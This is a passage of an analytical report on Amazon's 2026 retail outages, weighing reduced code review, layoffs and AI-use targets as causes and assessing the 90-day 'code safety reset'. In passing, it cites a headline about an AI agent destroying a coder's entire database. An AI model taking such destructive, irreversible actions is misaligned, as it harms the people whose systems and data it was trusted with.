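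In the study of the productivity drive, the number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Automated review filled much of the gap. The study found no jump in reverts, which suggests that a company can reduce human review for some time without obvious damage. But a rare, severe outage might not show up in the revert rate.

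Review of human-written code seems to have become less thorough too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. By June 2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines had dropped to 36 percent of their early-2024 level for pull requests that used AI, and to 46 percent for those that did not. Reviewers may have had less to criticise, or may have left routine comments to automated tools. But we would expect a fall in both groups if AI had left reviewers with less attention for each pull request.

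The evidence about Amazon is mostly anecdotal. An anonymous Amazon engineer told Fortune that people were relying on AI so much that "essentially they stop reviewing the code altogether" (Nolan, 2026, *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*). The engineer gave no figures and may have been describing only one team. The remark is consistent with NDTV's report that AI-driven output had strained Amazon's review process, but neither source connects this strain to a particular outage.

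### Did the layoffs contribute?

The second explanation is that Amazon cut too many experienced people. James Gosling, who created the Java programming language and used to work at AWS, made this argument on LinkedIn in March 2026. In a copy posted by the Mastodon user morgan (2026), he told Amazon's senior management that the outages were "entirely your fault". He wrote that managers had pressured engineers to do things they knew were unsafe, and that many senior engineers had left in disgust or lost their jobs because they were expensive. He also called AI coding tools "still a science experiment", but he mainly blamed management.

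Gosling knows the company well, but he said his information about senior engineers came from former colleagues, and he didn't link their departure to a specific failure in the post. His account matches the developers' claim, reported by heise, that critical problems increased after the job cuts. Amazon denied any connection, and heise gives no figures from either side.

The argument is plausible because experienced engineers catch much of the bad code, so a company that loses senior staff while producing more AI-written code loses some of the people best able to correct it. In a July 2025 survey by the cloud company Fastly, which Nolan cites, nearly 30 percent of senior developers said that correcting AI output used up most of the time it had saved them, compared with 17 percent of junior developers.

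The timing of the layoffs and the kinds of jobs cut weaken the case. The trend in the briefing note reportedly began in the third quarter of 2025, before the October layoffs, so those cuts can't explain how it started. Roytburg also reported that the October layoffs mostly affected middle managers, who probably review less code than engineers. But the January cuts came closer to the March outages, and Amazon had already cut more than 27,000 jobs in 2022 and 2023. No public figures show how many people left the teams that run the shopping site.

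Layoffs and AI can also both increase the number of changes each engineer has to review. Suppose 100 engineers review 1,000 changes a week, or ten each. If AI raises the number of changes to 1,500, each engineer has 15 to review. If layoffs remove 20 engineers but the number of changes stays at 1,000, each has 12 or 13. If both happen, each has about 19. An outage that results from a rushed review would then have both causes, and Amazon's separate denials about layoffs and AI-written code would not address the combination.

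### Pressure to use AI

A third explanation is Amazon's targets for AI use. The best-known target is for 80 percent of developers to use AI weekly. TechRadar and Telecomlive's *Amazon wants 80% of its developers to use AI for coding* both attribute the figure to the Financial Times, so it has only one source. The target is believable because Amazon acknowledged this kind of measurement of AI use in its October 2026 memo to engineers.

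The 80 percent target refers to developers, not changes, so it can't be used as *s* to calculate relative risk. It is compatible with very different risks, depending on how often those developers use AI. If 80 percent of developers used AI for one change in ten, and everyone made the same number of changes, 8 percent of changes would involve AI. With AI involved in one incident in four, the relative risk would then be nearly 4. If they used it for nine changes in ten, the share would be 72 percent and the relative risk about 0.13.

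Pressure to use AI could raise the failure rate even if the tools stayed the same. Engineers who are free to choose will tend to use AI where they have found it reliable. With a target to meet, some will also use it for work they would otherwise have done themselves, including work it does badly. Studies of voluntary users could therefore underestimate the risk at a company that pushes everyone to use AI. This argument is close to Gosling's complaint, and to Quinn's criticism that Amazon pushed AI on its staff and then blamed them for the results.

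Little direct evidence shows that targets have this effect. He and colleagues found that output barely changed when the chief technology officer announced the goal, and rose mainly as individual developers started using AI and gained experience. The company had given them unlimited access to the tools and encouraged them to experiment, so the result may not apply to a workplace where people fear for their jobs. The researchers also didn't estimate how the goal itself affected outages.

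Amazon could separate these explanations better than outsiders can, because job cuts, AI use and review load probably changed by different amounts in different teams. If incidents rose most in teams that lost reviewers but used little AI, the layoffs would be the better explanation. If they rose most in teams that kept their staff but doubled their output with AI, the volume of code would be the better explanation. If AI-assisted changes failed more often than other changes of similar risk within the same team, that would be the "compelling evidence" Amazon says it hasn't seen.

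## What did Amazon change, and would it have prevented these outages?

Amazon's main response was a "code safety reset", 90 days of stricter rules for changes to about 335 important retail systems. If engineers had followed these rules on 5 March, the change that brought down the shop could not have gone live without approval, though reviewers might still have missed the fault in it. The rules are less suited to preventing the failure involving an outdated wiki page, because a reviewer who trusts the same page can approve the same mistake.

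Nearly everything known about the reset comes from internal documents that Business Insider described and other outlets summarised. Amazon did not mention the reset in its 11 March post.

### What the rules required

The reset applied to Tier-1 systems, whose failure can directly affect customers. Canadian Occupational Safety gives ordering and payments as examples. According to The Mainstream's *Amazon launches 90-day safety reset after major outages hit Tier-1 systems*, each of the 335 systems had experienced several incidents affecting orders since the previous year. If so, Amazon picked them partly for their poor record, and the rules may not have covered an equally critical system that had not yet failed.

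That detail also supports Treadwell's claim that the trouble began well before March. But it doesn't show how many incidents there were, because a single outage can affect dozens of systems.

According to NDTV, engineers working on these systems had to get two people to review their work, use an internal tool for documentation and approval, and use an automated system that applies Amazon's central reliability rules. Particle.news' *Amazon Imposes 90-Day Code Safety Reset After Retail Outages* identifies the documentation tool as Modeled Change Management and adds that directors and vice presidents had to audit changes to live systems. Particle.news is an aggregator and a weak source, but The Times of India's *Amazon orders 90-day reset* also says the policy affected leaders at both levels. These requirements added to Amazon's existing policies.

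Particle.news calls the review requirement "two-person reviews", which could mean the author and one reviewer. That would add little, since Liguori described review by one teammate as normal practice in 2020. NDTV's wording suggests two reviewers besides the author. None of these accounts mentions a minimum rank for reviewers, so the reset as reported doesn't include the disputed rule about senior sign-off.

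Treadwell told staff that the temporary practices would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the shop. Friction is anything that makes a change slower or harder to make. Software companies usually try to remove it, because small, frequent changes are easier to check and undo than large, rare ones. Amazon's friction was "controlled" because it applied only where mistakes are expensive. For example, an engineer changing how the checkout calculates tax had to document the change and find two reviewers, while one correcting a sentence about gift-wrapping could work as before.

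If the extra checks cost $500 in staff time per change and cut the chance of a serious failure from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, they pay for themselves only when a failure costs more than $1 million. A broken checkout at Amazon would easily cost more than that, so the checks are worthwhile for changes that could cause one, but not for changes that risk only a typo in the gift-wrapping text.

### Did the rules single out AI?

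As reported, the reset's rules, including the requirement for two reviewers, applied to every change in covered systems such as the checkout, whether or not the engineer used AI. This makes it easier to believe Amazon's denial that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools.

Amazon was still less than candid in its denial. Many engineers who worked with AI tools faced new approval requirements in March because they also worked on Tier-1 systems. Someone who read only Amazon's post could easily have concluded that approvals hadn't changed. Canadian Occupational Safety gave a fuller picture by reporting both the reset and the denial, and understood Amazon to mean that reports of sweeping, AI-specific rules were overstated.

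There are good practical reasons not to limit the rules to AI-assisted changes. If only those changes needed a second reviewer, someone would have to decide whether a change counts when the engineer asked an assistant one question and then wrote the code alone. Engineers in a hurry would also have a reason to hide their use of AI. And such a rule might not have covered the 5 March deployment, which accounts for nearly all of the reported losses and has no reported link to an AI tool.

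### Fixed rules and AI reviewers

Treadwell described the 90-day rules as temporary. NDTV quotes him as promising that Amazon would "in parallel" invest in "more durable solutions, including both deterministic and agentic safeguards". NDTV describes these safeguards as part of the three-month reset, but the quotation suggests a longer project alongside it.

A deterministic safeguard is a fixed rule that always gives the same result for the same input. For example, a deployment system could block any change to the checkout that lacks two recorded approvals. An agentic safeguard uses an AI agent that chooses what to examine. In the earlier Chicago warehouse example, an engineer enters 18:00 local time into a system that expects UTC. An agent might open the program that reads the setting, notice the mismatch and warn the engineer before the change goes live.

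Fixed rules catch only the errors that someone has anticipated, so a check for time zone mistakes exists only if someone thought to write one. An AI reviewer could notice a problem that nobody anticipated, but it might also miss a problem that it would catch on another run, since AI models can answer the same question differently each time. NDTV presents this variability as the reason AI fits badly into processes that demand complete accuracy. Fixed rules can be inaccurate too, because a rule with a mistake in it will be wrong every time.

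An AI reviewer could also miss a problem like the wiki failure. If it checks a change against the company's documentation, it may rely on the same outdated page that misled the engineer. It would need to check the running system or its code instead. Even then, it would be sensible for the agent only to advise and for a fixed rule to limit how many warehouses one change can reach, since that limit works even if the agent misses the problem.

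AWS has since published *Project C2* (Brooker, 2026), which describes a way to find bugs by combining AI models with automated reasoning, the use of mathematical logic to prove or disprove facts about a program. AWS used it to find more than 800 bugs in 22 open-source projects and is applying it to some of its own services. Many of the bugs it found appear only when events happen in a particular order, such as when two processes change the same record at once. If the 5 March fault was of this kind, a similar check might have found it before deployment. But it would not help if an engineer gave a correct program the wrong setting.

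### Testing the rules against the two failures

Requiring engineers to use the documentation and approval tool best addresses the 5 March outage, because the change that caused it reportedly went live without formal documentation and approval. The rule will be more effective if the deployment system rejects any change without an approved record, because engineers under pressure may ignore an instruction from managers. Amazon had already made peer review mandatory for production access after the Kiro incident at AWS, but that rule either didn't cover the retail business or failed to stop the 5 March change.

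Approval would have helped only if a reviewer had noticed the fault in the code. Amazon has never explained what the fault was, so outsiders can't tell whether a reviewer would have seen it. A reviewer might easily spot a missing line in the payment code but miss a fault that appears only under heavy traffic. The documentation could still have helped if it included a plan for undoing the change, which companies often make engineers write in advance. A tested plan might have shortened a six-hour outage even if everyone had approved the faulty code.

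In the wiki failure, documentation would have helped only if it showed where the advice came from. If an engineer linked to the wiki page, rather than writing only "new cut-off time, as agreed", a colleague could check the advice and might notice that the page was old.

The second reviewer adds less protection when both reviewers rely on the same wrong information. Suppose engineers propose 100 faulty changes and each reviewer independently catches 60 percent of the faults. One reviewer lets 40 through, and two let 16 through. But if 30 of the 100 changes follow an outdated page that everyone on the team believes, those 30 will get past any number of reviewers who rely on that page. For errors of this kind, one reviewer from the team that rebuilt the system would help more than two from the engineer's own team.

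It is also unclear whether the requirement would have covered the wiki failure. NDTV and Particle.news describe reviews of code changes, and Amazon has not disclosed whether the engineer altered code, changed a setting or ran a command. If the engineer changed a setting and Amazon applied the rule only to code, the mistake could have gone live without review.

Automated checks could have done the most to limit both failures, but the public descriptions don't list the rules the system applied. A rule requiring gradual rollout would be the most valuable. The first stage of the process Liguori described sends at most a tenth of an area's requests to a new version. If Amazon lost the reported 6.3 million orders evenly over six hours, it lost about 1.05 million an hour. A fault confined to a tenth of shoppers for one hour would have lost Amazon about 105,000 orders.

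This estimate assumes that the 5 March change skipped such a rollout and that its fault would have appeared within the hour. Even with a rollout like this, a fault that corrupts data shared by every machine would spread beyond the first group. For the wiki failure, the equivalent would be to try a new setting on a small part of the shop. Ordinary monitoring can miss a wrong delivery date, so a check would also have to compare the results with what shoppers should see. It could raise an alarm if a tenth of delivery dates in a city suddenly moved by a day.

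Audits by directors and vice presidents probably would not have stopped either failure on the day it happened. Senior managers would be auditing changes that engineers had already made, and they are unlikely to spot a wrong time zone. Audits are more useful for finding habits. If engineers had often bypassed the approval process in January and February, an audit could have shown this before a bypass led to an outage. Audits also make it harder for managers to press engineers for speed and later blame them for taking shortcuts.

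None of the reported rules covers the wiki page or how an AI tool uses old documents. Amazon said it had dealt with that issue separately and updated its internal guidance, but it did not publish that guidance. An engineer could therefore have followed every rule of the reset and still received similar bad advice based on another outdated page.

### The price of the extra checks

If a team of ten engineers makes 50 changes a week and each takes half an hour to review, having one reviewer per change takes 25 hours a week. Having two takes 50 hours, or five per engineer. Amazon imposed this extra work after two rounds of job cuts, while AI tools were increasing the number of changes that needed review.

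Waiting time also grows, because a change can't go ahead until the slower reviewer has finished. If each reviewer independently has an 80 percent chance of responding the same day, both will do so only 64 percent of the time.

Engineers can respond to these delays in ways that defeat the purpose of the approval rules. They can combine five small changes into one large change so that they need approval only once. The large change is harder to review, and if it fails, they have to work out which of the five parts caused the failure. They can also make a change through a route that the rules don't cover. The Surfing Complexity blogger had warned about this kind of workaround months before the outages.

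Waiting for a second reviewer could do the most harm during an outage, because the repair is itself a change to a critical system. The 5 March figures imply that Amazon lost an average of about 17,500 orders a minute. At that rate, a 20-minute wait would have meant 350,000 lost orders, almost three times the reported loss in the 2 March incident. Amazon presumably allowed a faster route for emergencies, as it did in the process that Liguori described, but no such route appears in the accounts of the reset.

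These drawbacks seem reasonable for 335 systems over three months, given that one outage reportedly lost millions of orders. They would be harder to justify if the requirements were permanent and covered every system, which is probably why Treadwell wanted automated safeguards to follow. An automated check can apply the same rule to a thousand changes a day without creating a backlog, though engineers have to write the rule and keep it up to date.

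### What happened after the 90 days?

If the 90-day period began with the meeting on 10 March, it ended on 8 June 2026, but Amazon has not said when it began. As of early December 2026, Amazon doesn't appear to have announced whether the rules lapsed, continued or became permanent, or whether it built the durable safeguards that Treadwell promised.

Amazon also hasn't published figures on whether the reset worked. A fall in outages would be weaker evidence than it seems if Amazon chose the systems because they had recently failed, since such systems tend to fail less often afterward anyway, an effect called regression to the mean. Suppose a retailer has 1,000 equally reliable systems, each averaging one incident every two quarters. By chance alone, about 90 of them will have two or more incidents in a given quarter, with an average of about 2.2 each. In the next quarter, those 90 will average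 about 0.5 again, a fall of more than three quarters even if the company changes nothing.

Amazon could account for the effect by comparing the 335 systems with others that had similar records but stayed outside the rules, if there were any. It could also count how often reviewers or automated checks stopped a dangerous change, which would be more direct evidence that the friction was worthwhile.

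### The October 2026 guideline for engineers

The clearest later change at Amazon was to how it judges engineers across the company. On 27 October 2026, Terkowitz, a vice president and distinguished engineer in Amazon's stores division, published the memo that accompanied a new role guideline for the company's software engineers, which senior engineers from across Amazon had written.

They decided not to define good practice with AI because they thought any definition "will likely look antiquated by this time next year". The guideline instead focuses on an engineer's effect on customers, the business and the team, which leaves little room for detailed instructions on how to review AI-produced work. It most naturally means that engineers are responsible for the results of their work whatever tools they use, and Terkowitz appeals to their "strong ownership". That principle fits the March reset,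 which treated changes the same whether or not AI had helped to make them.

Holding engineers responsible for results is a poor substitute for reviewing their changes, however, because severe outages are rare. Imagine that a careful engineer causes one severe outage in every 20,000 changes and a careless one causes one in every 10,000. If both make 200 changes a year, the careful engineer has a 1 percent chance of causing a severe outage that year and the careless one a 2 percent chance. A manager who looks only at outcomes could almost never tell them apart. Terkowitz acknowledges that outcomes can be slow to appear and hard to measure, which is why Amazon had sometimes counted code changes and reviews instead. But if the number of reviews becomes a target, the easiest way to complete more of them is to read less carefully.

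Amazon also eased some of the pressure to use AI for its own sake. *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) reports that the company issued its guideline on AI use after deciding to shut down an internal leaderboard of AI use. The leaderboard had encouraged "tokenmaxxing", or running AI tools to push up a usage count. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) summarises the guideline as advice to embrace AI while recognising when it doesn't help.

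Engineers now have official permission to report that current AI tools don't benefit their work. The memo quoted in Neely (2026), *A finding, not a failing (Amazon)*, calls this "a finding, not a failing" and tells engineers to document the reasons, share them with colleagues and take them to their manager. An engineer working on Amazon's shop who notices that an assistant keeps repeating advice from old wiki pages could report the problem before anyone acts on it.

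Neely, a consultant on technology and AI governance, doubts that the permission will be enough. The same memo recommends watching the tenth percentile of AI adoption, roughly the level of use that separates the least frequent tenth of users from the rest, to find teams that aren't embracing the tools, and it warns that people who don't adopt AI are falling behind. An engineer with a good reason to distrust a tool may therefore look the same in the figures as one who refuses to learn it. Neely's objection is persuasive because people tend to withhold bad news when they think it could hurt their careers, and managers would need to hear warnings about unreliable tools before an outage.

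Amazon has also continued to prize speed. In *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook*, Bishop (2026) reported for GeekWire that the new guideline puts results for customers ahead of how much AI engineers use. The same article describes Velocity Labs, a previously unreported AWS team that took an open-source AI model from concept to public release in less than a week. A typical change in the process Liguori described in 2020 needed four or five business days just to reach every Region. The comparison is loose, since releasing a model for download can't stop shoppers from paying. But teams that can build a product in a few days will find each day of waiting for approval harder to accept, so controlled friction may be harder to maintain than it was to introduce.
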